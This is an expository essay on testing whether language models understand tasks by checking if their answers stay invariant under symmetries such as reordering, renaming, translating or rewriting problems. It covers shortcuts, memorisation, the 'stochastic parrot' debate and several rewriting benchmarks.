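Weyl also noticed that geometry and physics have different symmetry groups. If congruence, or sameness of shape and size, is the only basic relation, then doubling every length is a symmetry, because any two congruent figures are still congruent afterwards. It is not a symmetry of physics, where atoms set an absolute scale. In an exam question, doubling every length in a diagram doesn't affect whether two triangles have the same shape. But if the diagram shows a bridge and the question is whether it will stand, doubling can change the answer, because it multiplies the weight by eight but the cross-section of the supports by only four.

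This circularity remains even in physics. In a passage from Weyl's book *Symmetry* that Brading and Castellani (2009) reprint in *Classic texts*, two frames of reference are equally admissible if the laws of nature take the same form in both, and the laws are invariant under the changes that link admissible frames. Weyl admitted that nature "may not always give a clear answer" about which changes make up this group.

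The relevant transformations are harder to identify in the social sciences. Federica Russo, a philosopher of science whom Lopez-Paz also quotes, describes how researchers test a causal claim when they cannot run experiments. They divide a population into subpopulations or environments and check whether the claim holds in each. Russo says there is no "golden recipe" for choosing the environments, because deciding what the population and its relevant divisions are is a major part of the research. Many requests to language models present the same difficulty. For example, someone who asks whether a small town needs a second school has no list of the changes to the town that would leave the answer unchanged.

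### One prompt, two tasks

With a language model, the definition could refer to either of two tasks, since the prompt "47+38=" is both text to continue and a sum to work out. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that does mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". Predicting the text and solving the problem have different symmetries.

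As a hypothetical example of the conflict, suppose people write 8 after "3+5=" 99 percent of the time. After "47+38=", they write 85 in 90 percent of cases and 75 in the other 10 percent, because they forget to carry. Adding 44 to the 3 and 33 to the 5 turns the first sum into the second, and should raise the answer by 77, from 8 to 85. A model that respects this symmetry and gives 8 a probability of 0.99 must also give 85 a probability of 0.99, whereas a model that perfectly predicts the text would give 85 a probability of 0.90.

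The training loss favours the predictor. With probabilities of 0.90 for 85 and 0.10 for 75, the average loss on the answer is

−0.9 log 0.90 − 0.1 log 0.10 ≈ 0.33.

With 0.99 and 0.01 it is

−0.9 log 0.99 − 0.1 log 0.01 ≈ 0.47.

A calculator that assigns probability 1 to 85 incurs infinite loss the first time someone writes 75. So if people make more mistakes on some sums than on others, a perfect predictor of their text has to break the symmetry of addition.

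A perfect predictor breaks the symmetry in its probabilities, though not necessarily in its top choice. The most probable answers are still 8 and 85, so a program that always printed the top choice would get both sums right. It would fail on a sum that most people get wrong. If 75 followed "47+38=" in 55 percent of cases, for example, the program would print 75. The same can happen with facts. Lopez-Paz imagines training text that repeats "The capital of France is Berlin", so that a model which correctly reflects the text answers "Berlin". Context can also reduce the asymmetry. People make fewer mistakes in answer keys, so a perfect predictor would give 85 a higher probability under the heading "Answer key".

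Real models are imperfect predictors, and McCoy and colleagues describe a separate way in which the frequency of text can affect them, even when the text contains no mistakes. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

In a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, each coded text has only one possible message, so P(output), how common a message is in general, should make no difference. But if a model estimates P(input | output) imprecisely, several messages look possible, and the model is more likely to choose a common one. GPT-4, a 2023 model that current ones have long overtaken, decoded 51 percent of messages that were likely sentences and 13 percent of those that were unlikely word sequences. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a starker case, in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the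 time when there were 30 but only 17 percent when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

The frequency of the task mattered, as well as the frequency of the answer. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. Someone who knows the method can use it with any two constants. Further training may remove much of this unevenness, but it is still unclear whether to call it a failure to understand linear functions or a side effect of understanding text.

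### Which task to credit the model with

Defining a model's task as whatever its developers trained it to do can help predict where it will do badly, but is a poor guide to what it understands. McCoy and colleagues argue for looking at models this way, and compare it with how biologists explain animals' abilities. Clark's nutcrackers, which live on thousands of stored seeds, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored food. McCoy and colleagues used the approach to predict correctly where GPT-4 would do badly. But by this definition, a perfect predictor that gives 75 a tenth of the probability would have a flawless grasp of its task, and we could no longer ask whether it understood addition. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but we don't conclude that a person doing sums understands only reproduction. McCoy and colleagues don't draw the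 equivalent conclusion about models; they claim only that some problems are harder for models than others.

Present models also have more than one training objective, so no single objective settles what their task is. Developers follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, which Højer describes as encouraging long chains of reasoning. If the reward is 1 for the correct sum, 85, and 0 for anything else, the best policy is always to answer 85. An objective that rewards correct sums therefore has the symmetry of addition, which text prediction lacks. The objective can also affect how a network's internal representations form. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trained three small networks of identical design on an artificial language, one to predict the next token, one to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and one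 to do both. In the network that only judged grammar, changes in the internal representations were closely tied to gains in performance.

Another answer is that the task is whatever the user asks for. Someone who types "47+38=" into a chat window almost certainly wants 85. A novelist who wants a seven-year-old's homework, with believable mistakes, is setting a different task, and 75 might be a good answer to it. This fits how people usually talk about understanding, since they would say a person can understand the sum without knowing how children get it wrong.

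However, requests are often incomplete, and completing one can change its symmetries. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this in simple networks. As a target is specified one feature at a time, each new independent feature rules out some of the parameter changes that left the earlier features unchanged. Requests behave similarly, although the relevant changes are to inputs rather than parameters. For example, the premises of a "Who is tallest?" puzzle can be in any order. If the user adds "and if two people tie, name the one you read about first", reordering the premises is no longer a symmetry of puzzles with ties.

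A third possibility is to work backwards from behaviour and credit the model with the task that best explains its answers, including its mistakes. The model described earlier, which names the shortest person whenever someone asks for the tallest, fails the task the user set. But "it finds the shortest person" explains all its answers, and one might reasonably say that it understands height and has misread the question. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) offers this type of explanation for models that followed unfamiliar rules in tasks resembling invented languages. It accepts that models learn from patterns, but argues that these patterns must be more abstract than which symbols occur together. The explanation also doesn't have to match a particular mechanism. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on language models and linguistics, argues that a pattern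 can be real and explanatory without mapping neatly onto a single one.

The best explanation of a model's answers may not be an abstract task. According to *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), everyday problems about causes depend so much on their specific content that people and language models rarely gain by replacing the details with an abstract model. If that is right, a model's answers about leaking roofs and late trains may have no common structure worth naming. A more serious problem is that defining the task as whatever best explains the model's answers can make success automatic, because every model is perfect at the task of giving the answers it gives. To avoid this, we would have to consider only tasks that someone could describe without looking at the model, and we would still be choosing the task to suit the model.

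The user's request is the best choice of task for the definition because it determines the right answers independently of the model's answers. The training objective is still useful for predicting where a model will break a symmetry, and the explanation of the model's behaviour is useful for finding out what it does instead.

### Rough symmetries

Reordering the premises of a height puzzle preserves its meaning exactly, but paraphrasing the puzzle, translating it or changing its names often preserves the meaning only roughly. Models' answers shift under these less exact changes, and some of the shifts may be justified because the meaning has changed slightly.

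Small changes in meaning add up over a series of paraphrases. "Ali is taller than Chen" is close to "Ali is bigger than Chen", which is close to "Ali is heavier than Chen", but the first and last sentences state different facts. If both steps were symmetries, their combination would be one too, and a question about height would need the same answer as a question about weight. Rough paraphrases therefore don't form a group, and a problem has no sharply bounded orbit under them. If each paraphrase changes the right answer's probabilities by at most δ, then n paraphrases in a row may change them by as much as nδ.

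Translation can also add or lose information. German has separate words for a male and a female cousin, so a translator of "my cousin is taller than me" has to find out the cousin's sex or guess. Translating back into English drops that detail. Dewar (2016), in *Symmetries in physics, metaphysics, and logic*, suggests thinking of a physical theory's symmetries as ways of translating the theory into itself. The comparison is helpful, but a symmetry has an exact inverse, and translation from English to German often doesn't. According to the philosopher Peter Kosso, whom Lopez-Paz cites, translation usually preserves the content that the words jointly express. Preserving that content is enough for a height puzzle but may not be enough for a joke or a contract.

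Names are trickier because they can be evidence. In a complete height puzzle, the premises settle the answer, so it doesn't matter what anyone is called. In a second puzzle, we know only that Chen is shorter than both Oscar and Emma, and we have to guess who is tallest. Oscar is the better guess because men are taller than women on average. If we swap the names Oscar and Emma, Oscar is still the better guess, although equivariance under renaming would require the answer to become Emma. Renaming is therefore a symmetry of the first puzzle but not of the second, where the premises leave the answer open and the names are evidence about it. Wording can also be evidence. For example, a medical question in technical vocabulary probably comes from someone who can use a technical answer.

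Højer's limit ε on how far a model's probabilities may move treats all movement as a fault. A fairer rule for rough symmetries would let the probabilities move as far as the evidence warrants. If a change of name should lower the probability of an answer from 0.60 to 0.55, a model that lowers it to 0.30 overreacts, and one that stays at 0.60 is slightly too rigid. But applying this rule requires someone to know that 0.55 is right, which brings back the circularity. Woodward, discussing science in general, accepts invariance up to some appropriate level of approximation. For tests of understanding, it is safer to use rough symmetries only on problems whose stated facts settle the answer so firmly that a slight change in meaning cannot alter it.

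### Testing what a model means by translating the question

An online essay, *Alignment from equivariance II*, proposes using translation to find out what a language model means, as distinct from the words it uses. Its author had hoped to express moral rules for AI as equivariance conditions. Critics pointed out that a slight change of wording may give a sentence a completely different representation inside a model, so rules about sentences might not carry over to their meanings.

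The proposed test starts with a question of the form "should I do X?". The examiner asks the model this question in English, has the same model translate it into German, and then asks the German version. The model is language-equivariant on that question if its answers match, as "yes" matches "ja" and "no" matches "nein". For longer answers, the model also has to judge whether its English and German replies are reasonable translations of each other. The author suggests that if models often pass, this would be a good argument that they mean something independent of what they say. The test is meant to identify the rules a model follows, and the author does not claim that it finds the morally right ones.

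A model that says "yes" and "ja" to everything passes, so the questions need to have different right answers. But a model could still pass by answering "no" whenever it sees "steal" and "nein" whenever it sees the German word "stehlen". Its English and German answers would match for "Should I steal the car?" and also for "Should I stop my friend from stealing the car?", where both answers are wrong. Agreement on many questions rules out chance, since a model that guessed at random would give matching answers to 20 yes-or-no questions only about once in a million attempts, but it doesn't rule out a crude rule that exists in both languages. To catch that, the examiner has to change the meaning as well as the language and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

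The model also does its own translating and marking. If it misreads an English word and translates the misreading, its two answers will agree about the wrong question. A separate translator would remove this problem. Lopez-Paz points out that different contexts given to one model are not independent sources, so comparing them can expose the effects of framing but not errors that run through all the training text. Such errors matter less here, because a model that says in both languages that Berlin is the capital of France is wrong about France but can still mean the same thing each time.

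Sometimes the two answers should differ. Someone who asks in German which number to call for an ambulance is probably in a country where 112 works, while the same question in English may come from the United States, where the number is 911. The language is evidence about the speaker, just as Oscar's name was evidence about height. The essay accepts that what counts as a mere detail is subjective and leaves the decision to the people in charge. When the question is a moral one, that decision may be most of what people disagree about. For example, two people who disagree about whether it matters that the victim of a theft is rich also disagree about which changes to the question are admissible.

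A commenter on the essay suggested checking the model's internal features as well as its answers, but added that it is hard to say which internal quantities should be equivariant. Such a check would distinguish a model that uses the keyword rule from one that has a shared representation of the question, which is the difference between the output reading and the solution reading. If only the answers are checked, a failure is more informative than a pass. When a model says "yes" in English and "nein" in German, its answer depends on the wording, provided the translation is good and the right answer doesn't depend on where the speaker lives.

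## What "pattern-matching" means

A model that answers "no" to every question containing "steal" is matching patterns in the usual sense, because it relies on a feature that doesn't determine the correct answer. But people who say language models "only match patterns" can mean several mechanisms. A model might copy stored text, or count which words usually follow which. It might take a shortcut by using a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer. It might combine many narrow rules that each cover a few cases. Or it might recognise a familiar type of problem, retrieve a solution template and fill in the details. Models using these mechanisms would behave differently from one another when someone rewrites a height puzzle, adds more people or uses names the model has never seen.

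| If the model… | Rewritten puzzle | Longer puzzle | Unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies stored text | fails, unless it has stored that version too | fails | fails |
| counts short word sequences | gives its usual answer | gives its usual answer | gives its usual answer, never a new name |
| gives the first name in the text (a shortcut) | fails when the tallest person no longer comes first | succeeds if the tallest person comes first | succeeds if the tallest person comes first |
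| combines narrow rules | succeeds if it has a rule for the new wording | fails if any step lacks a rule | fails, because no rule covers them |
| fills in a template | succeeds if it still recognises the type of puzzle | succeeds if the template has room for more people | succeeds |

### Copying and counting

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that memorisation typically survives only small changes of wording. Memorisation can still produce a perfect score, however. Lopez-Paz describes a transformer that adds three-digit binary numbers without error but may fail on four-digit ones. There are only eight three-digit binary numbers, from 000 to 111, so a model could store all 64 possible sums. Four-digit numbers allow 256 sums, and the stored table would lack 192 of them.

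One can test whether a model has memorized a text by giving it the beginning and asking for the rest. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with nine language models, using the first 40 percent of some popular riddles. The models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word, which they could do only from memory. This shows that a model has stored a riddle, but not that it would be unable to solve the riddle without having memorized it.

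Counting fails in a different way. An n-gram model, the kind of word-counting predictor Shannon tried, usually uses only the previous five words or fewer. The question "Who is the tallest?" already fills five places if the question mark counts as a word, so a five-word model gives the same answer to every height puzzle. Its answer is invariant under rewriting, but only because it doesn't use the premises. To use them, it would need a context of about two dozen words, and it would have useful counts only for puzzles that occur word for word in the training text. Counting sequences that long therefore amounts to copying. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) notes that transformers can represent n-gram models exactly, so a transformer's design doesn't rule out this mechanism, but reliable answers to new puzzles do.

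### Shortcuts

The standard example of a shortcut is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Suppose it trains on 1,000 photographs: 450 of cows on grass, 450 of camels on sand, 50 of cows on sand and 50 of camels on grass. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" classifies 900 of them correctly. If the classifier learns this rule and memorises the 100 exceptions, its training error is zero. On new photographs in the same proportions, it is right 90 percent of the time, but it labels every cow on sand a camel.

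Changing the background is a symmetry of this task, since a cow on sand is still a cow. But the classifier changes its answer whenever the background changes from grass to sand. If a camel replaces the cow on the grass, the answer should change but doesn't. So the classifier is too sensitive to the background and excessively invariant to the animal.

The training loss can't reveal the shortcut, because a rule about the animals' shapes would fit the same 1,000 photographs no better. Lopez-Paz suggests that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that covers most of the examples and then memorise the rest. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* argues that common patterns come first because they receive more frequent and more consistent updates during training. It says this favours generalisation, since a general rule applies to more examples than an isolated fact does.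 But it can also favour a shortcut. Shape covers all 1,000 photographs and colour only 900, yet a network may still rely on colour if it is much easier to extract from a picture.

In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) ran a similar test with letters instead of backgrounds. They trained T5, an early language model from Google, on four small tasks, such as deciding whether a sequence of letters was a palindrome. In one version, every training sequence used one set of ten letters and every test sequence used another. T5 scored between 88 and 100 percent, so it performed well on letters that were absent from the task's training data.

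In the other version, palindromes used one set of letters during training and non-palindromes used the other, and the test swapped the sets. T5's accuracy on this and the two other classification tasks fell to between 0 and 10 percent. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so T5 had learned the shortcut of matching letters to answers. The same network had generalised to new letters when this shortcut wasn't available.

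Adding a few counterexamples to the training data sometimes fixed this. When 10 percent of the training sequences broke the link between letters and answers, T5 scored at least 90 percent on palindromes, but it never exceeded 30 percent at detecting whether a sequence contained a repeated letter. It did much better when it had to write out a copy or reversal of a sequence, scoring 72 to 75 percent without any counterexamples. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggested that the written text served as an external memory, so T5 could handle one position at a time, while a classifier has to work everything out in one step. They also warned that even success with new letters doesn't prove that a network has learned an abstract rule. It might, for instance, recognise identical letters by comparing the numbers that represent them.

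T5 is now mainly of historical interest. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* reported in 2026 that more recent models have followed unfamiliar rules in tasks resembling invented languages, so the failures with swapped letters don't show a general limit of language models. The failures still clearly show that training data can determine whether a network learns a rule or a shortcut.

### Narrow rules

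*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines the idea of narrow rules precisely. Suppose "Ali's mother" and "Bo's sister" refer to the same person, and the training text gives the same employer and birthplace for both. A learner might conclude that the two phrases are interchangeable. If the text also states that Bo's sister drives a van, the learner can work out what Ali's mother drives. The paper calls such phrases functionally equivalent and measures the evidence for this by k, the number of contexts in which both have appeared with the same result. One shared context is weak evidence, since two different people can have the same employer.

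The coverage of a training set is every input that a learner can reach from the training examples through such substitutions. A learner that relies on substitution alone can only guess outside the coverage. To test this, Chang and colleagues trained small transformers on two-step problems built from random tables of 50 symbols, which left no other regularity to exploit. Accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, no matter how long the models trained. The models learned cases inside the coverage much faster when the training set held a lot of evidence for them than when it held little.

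This mechanism needs a lot of data. For n symbols, Chang and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to handle every new combination of familiar steps grows roughly as nᶜ, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as many examples. Making the model about 20 times larger didn't change the exponent. Adding a third step raised it to 2.58, but it fell to 1.76 when the models learned to write down the intermediate results. This fits the suggestion that T5 used its written output as memory.

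Substitution also explains why models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", a known weakness described in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026). Chang and colleagues point out that a learner relying on substitution has no basis for this inference unless the training data link the two forms. Researchers have also found narrow rules inside models that do arithmetic, so the mechanism is not confined to artificial tasks.

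### Templates

In a popular riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is the horse's name. Fascendini and colleagues changed the day of departure to Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. They altered 30 riddles like this and gave both versions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered 84.9 percent of the original riddles acceptably but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. A group of 100 people answered 50.5 percent of the originals acceptably and 80.5 percent of the altered ones.

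About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more likely they were to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. We would expect both results from a model that retrieves a template. Renaming the cowboy would probably not reveal the problem, because a template has a slot for the name. To reveal it, an examiner has to change the riddle's logic while keeping its appearance.

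The nine models had no chance to reason at length before answering, and they differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a literal answer on most of the altered riddles. Expecting a trick is also arguably good statistics, since questions worded like riddles nearly always contain one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that a model which relies on this expectation still isn't checking what the question requires. That is fair, but it applies only to questions that resemble riddles. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* suggests that a model that fails altered brainteasers may go wrong only on questions close to a famous text and use a more general method elsewhere. A score on altered riddles is therefore poor evidence about how the same model solves equations.

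### Symmetries are patterns too

One objection to contrasting symmetry with pattern-matching is that a symmetry is itself a pattern. The irrelevance of premise order is a regularity in the training data, so a network that learns it has learned a pattern. The work on substitution strengthens this objection. Swapping "Ali's mother" and "Bo's sister" is reversible and preserves the answer, so it is a symmetry of the task. A learner that only substitutes phrases therefore already respects symmetries, though only those in its training examples.

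The objection is correct, and the useful contrast is between patterns that determine the answer and patterns that don't. Let φ(x) be the feature of the input that a model uses. The feature determines the answer when

φ(x) = φ(x′) implies f(x) = f(x′), for all inputs x and x′.

The colour of the background fails this condition, because both cows and camels can stand on grass. The ordering of the people in a height puzzle satisfies it. But so does the complete text of the puzzle, which is the feature that a lookup table uses. A good feature must therefore also ignore the changes that don't matter:

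φ(g·x) = φ(x), for every symmetry g that leaves the answer the same.

The ordering of the people satisfies this second condition, but the complete text does not. Together, the two conditions express van Fraassen's requirement that a solution depend only on the relevant features.

The remaining difference is mostly in how many cases the learner's knowledge covers. A learner may discover from examples that 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are interchangeable, and do the same for a thousand other pairs. Or it may use the fact that x + y = y + x for all numbers, including those it has never seen. Chang and colleagues call only the first pattern-matching and treat the second as a separate mechanism, because it relies on a property of the whole function. This boundary is sensible, but it doesn't separate models from people, because people also match patterns in everyday reasoning, according to *Reasoning as Pattern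 Matching*.

A feature that doesn't determine the answer can still be good evidence, as the names Oscar and Emma were when the premises didn't settle the question. Pattern-matching is a fair criticism of a model only when the input contains enough information to settle the question and the model relies on something else.

### Kelly's argument from levels of explanation

"Pattern-matching" can also describe what a model was trained to do rather than how it does it. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, separates the two with a scheme from the vision researcher David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Kelly accepts "pattern-matching" as a description of the problem, since next-token prediction rewards a model for learning regularities in text. But the phrase leaves the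 procedure almost entirely unspecified. Kelly compares it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the shape of the river's drainage system.

Kelly's evidence comes from research on how models work internally. For example, a language model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, researchers traced this ability to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The heads fell into seven groups with different jobs. Nobody could have inferred this arrangement from the training objective.

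Kelly's argument shows that a model trained to predict text doesn't necessarily rely only on shallow resemblances. It doesn't show that the model's procedure is a good one. Shortcuts, narrow rules and templates are procedures too, so claims that a model uses them need testing task by task. A single model may also use more than one procedure. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* argues that models can reason step by step on well-structured tasks but fall back on statistical pattern recognition when the next step is ambiguous.

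### The "stochastic parrot"

The best-known version of the charge comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mainly about the harms of large language models. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities (hence "stochastic") but "without any reference to meaning". The phrase "stochastic parrots" has since influenced popular and educational debate, as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) discusses. The 2021 paper didn't claim that language models are n-gram counters, though people often take the phrase to mean that. It noted that transformers take in much more context than n-gram models do.

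Later evidence has refuted the phrase as an account of how models produce text. A system that only stitched together stored sequences would not need the specialised components found in GPT-2 Small and could not follow the rules of an invented language. Bender and Alexander Koller were also wrong to argue in 2020 that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

The 2021 paper also claimed that models that did well on tests of language understanding did not actually understand language. Its evidence was that careful changes to the tests had removed spurious cues that the models were using. Those experiments showed that particular models took shortcuts on particular tests, but they couldn't establish that every language model always does. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* cites controlled studies in which models learned general rules of syntax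 and general algorithms.

The paper also denied that a model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". Kelly cites evidence that language models form internal representations of space, time and truth, and that altering them can change what the models write. This evidence counts against the denial if "model of the world" means any internal structure that represents the world. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the passage, instead takes it to mean that a language model reflects how people write about the world, not the state of the world itself. On this reading, even a model that can look up whether a train has left is only responding to more text.

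The claim also concerns intention and responsibility, which tests with rewritten problems don't measure. Salvaggio uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that writes fluently without informed intention or accountability. By that definition, a model that solved every height puzzle by an exact and general method could still be a stochastic parrot.

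## How language models answer rewritten problems

Rewritten problems test the output reading, which concerns only whether a model's answers follow a task's symmetries. The results depend heavily on how the examiner builds the test.

### Building a rewriting test

Testing a model this way requires rewritings that are certain to preserve the answer. The safest method is to change the structure behind the text and then write the text out again by a fixed rule. Tahmasebi and Weber did this for graphs. They renumbered the nodes, wrote each edge with its smaller number first, sorted the list of edges and then shuffled it. They also updated any node numbers in the question to match.

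Most orbits are too large to test completely. A graph with 24 dots has 24! renumberings, about 6 × 10²³, so Tahmasebi and Weber drew 16 random rewritings of each problem. When the answer should change with the rewriting, as the correct letter does when multiple-choice options are shuffled, the examiner has to translate each reply back to the original problem before comparing it with the others.

Randomness in the replies can also make an invariant model seem to change its answers. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers "Dana" 90 percent of the time on every version of a puzzle. It is invariant, because its probabilities are the same for every version. But if an examiner takes one reply to each of 16 versions, all 16 will be "Dana" only 19 percent of the time (0.9¹⁶), and the model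 will seem to change its answer on 81 percent of such puzzles. One remedy is greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token. Another is to collect many replies to each version and compare how often each answer occurs.

The flip rate is the share of problems on which the model's answer changes when the problem is rewritten. It rises with the number of versions, because each new version is another chance for the answer to change. With two versions instead of 16, the flip rate in the example above would be 18 percent. Flip rates from studies that used different numbers of versions are therefore not comparable.

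### Small models and votes over rewritings

Tahmasebi and Weber tested four small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and let them reason step by step before answering. For one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, the table compares the results of a single greedy reply, a majority vote over 16 replies to the same version of a problem, and a majority vote over one reply to each of 16 versions.

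| Task | One reply | Vote, one version | Vote, 16 versions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the lines, 8 dots | 99% | 99% | 100% | 12% |
| Count the lines, 24 dots | 42% | 82% | 92% | 94% |
| Count one dot's lines, 24 dots | 44% | 40% | 39% | 90% |
| Tallest of 5 people | 100% | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Tallest of 11 people | 51% | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Person at a given rank among 11 | 21% | 33% | 32% | 100% |

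Tahmasebi and Weber gave the model 100 puzzles that each asked which of five people was tallest. The model answered all 100 correctly as first written, but its answer changed on 51 of them when the researchers reordered and flipped the premises. It would have had a perfect score on a test that used only one wording per puzzle.

The model counted lines much less consistently as the graphs grew. Among the 24-dot graphs, it got all 16 versions right for only 6 percent, but at least one version right for 93 percent. The right answer was usually the most common one, so a vote over the versions gave the right answer for nearly all of that 93 percent. This method, called symmetrisation, makes the combined answer invariant without changing the model, so it is doubtful whether it adds any understanding.

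Voting doesn't help when most versions of a problem lead to the same kind of mistake. The model's count of a single dot's lines changed between versions on 90 percent of the 24-dot graphs, but on a typical graph only a minority of the answers were right. A list of each dot's neighbours contains the same information as a list of lines, but using it for 16-dot graphs raised accuracy at counting one dot's lines from 59 to 95 percent, because the model only had to look up one entry. Accuracy at counting all the lines fell from 81 to 15 percent, because each line now appeared twice.

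Voting can also lower accuracy. One task was to say whether a graph contains a cycle, a route along the lines that returns to its starting point without repeating any line. On graphs with eight dots and no cycle, all four models answered "yes" more often than not. This bias was present however the graph was written, so averaging over versions cannot remove it. A vote amplifies the majority answer, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 76 percent with one reply to 65 percent with a vote over 16 versions. Such losses were rare. Across 98 combinations of model, graph task and size, voting over 16 versions did significantly better than voting over 16 replies to one version in 24 cases and significantly worse in three.

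### How many rewritings are enough

Tahmasebi and Weber's theorem that more replies to one prompt cannot replace rewriting has a short proof. It compares two models that are equally likely to answer Dana or Chen on the original version of a puzzle. On each of the other 47 versions, the first model is more likely to answer Dana and the second is more likely to answer Chen. Averaged over the orbit, the first model's answer is clearly Dana and the second's is clearly Chen. But the two models behave identically on the original version, so no method of analysing only those replies can be right about both. Real models rarely behave this way, and repeated replies often helped a lot in the table above. The theorem shows only that repeated replies cannot be relied on to find the average over the orbit.

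A second theorem concerns how many rewritings are needed. Let F(g) be the model's scores for the possible answers on version g, and let F̄ be their average over the whole group G. Let A_S F be the average over a random sample S of rewritings, applied to whichever version the examiner starts from. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖A_S F − F̄‖ ≤ (8/3) √(log(|G|/δ) / |S|) · ‖F − F̄‖.

The double bars stand for the root-mean-square size over all starting versions, so ‖F − F̄‖ measures how much the model's scores depend on the wording. The inequality limits how much of that dependence remains after averaging over the sample.

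The number of rewritings required grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. The puzzle with eleven people has about 3.7 billion versions, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 22. The formula requires about 710 rewritings for 95 percent confidence that they will at least halve the dependence on wording. If the group were a billion times larger, the formula would require about 1,300.

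These numbers are high because the guarantee covers every possible model at once. With real models on graph problems, Tahmasebi and Weber found that the remaining dependence was close to 1/√|S|, so four rewritings were enough to halve it. The logarithm is still necessary for some groups. If ten premises can each be flipped, then for any nine combinations of flips there is some set of premises in which every combination flips an even number. A model whose answer depended on whether an odd or even number of those premises contained "shorter than" would give the same answer on all nine versions but a different answer on half of the orbit.

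### Training on varied formats, and paraphrases

Tahmasebi and Weber trained a tiny transformer to count the lines in graphs written in one standard format. When they rewrote the test graphs, the model changed its answer on 72 percent of them. Averaging its predictions over 16 rewritings raised its accuracy from 85 to 99.5 percent. Training on varied formats removed the problem completely, even when they rewrote only a tenth of the training examples.

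Most questions have no exact group of rewritings, so Tahmasebi and Weber also tried paraphrases. They had another small model, Phi-4-mini, reword descriptions of graphs, then checked whether each new description still contained the same lines. It did 88 percent of the time for graphs with 12 dots, but only 67 percent for graphs with 24. For the 12-dot graphs, voting over the correct paraphrases was 9.8 points more accurate at counting lines than voting over repeated replies. For the 24-dot graphs, voting over paraphrases reached 87 percent, compared with 100 percent for exact rewritings of the same graphs. Paraphrases written by Qwen2.5-7B itself were often nearly identical to one another and did not clearly improve counting.

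### FormInv and the invariance gap

Paraphrases are the main material of a test by Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*. They asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, and put each statement in several wordings. For example, "√x is at least 0" became "0 is at most √x". If a model is right on a share p of the wordings of a theorem, its invariance gap on that theorem is

gap = √(p(1 − p)).

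The gap is the standard deviation, across wordings of the same problem, of a score that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is 0 if the model gets every wording right or every wording wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if the model gets half of them right. One error in seven wordings gives a gap of 0.35.

More accurate models had smaller gaps. DeepSeek V3 was right 96.4 percent of the time and had an average gap of 0.069, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 86.0 percent of the time and had an average gap of 0.194. Across the nine models, the correlation between accuracy and the average gap was −0.965. Thomas and Thomas call this correlation an algebraic consequence of the formula, since both numbers are calculated from p, so it is not strong evidence that accuracy and invariance go together.

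A model's accuracy doesn't fully determine its gap, which also depends on whether its errors cluster on particular theorems. A model that gets 90 percent of the wordings of every theorem right has an average gap of 0.3. A model that gets every wording of nine theorems right and every wording of a tenth wrong is just as accurate, but its gap is 0. Thomas and Thomas tested for clustering by measuring the share of theorems that each model got right in every wording, then shuffling its errors randomly among all the questions and measuring again. The real share was about nine percentage points higher on average, so the errors did cluster. But the spread between the best and worst models was 40 points with shuffled errors and 32 with real ones, so most of the difference between models came from accuracy alone.

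A fairer comparison uses only the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one other wording wrong for 2 of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 18. Most of the other models fell in between and were too close together to rank. Thomas and Thomas also sampled eight replies to each wording and found that almost all of the changes in Haiku's answers were systematic rather than random.

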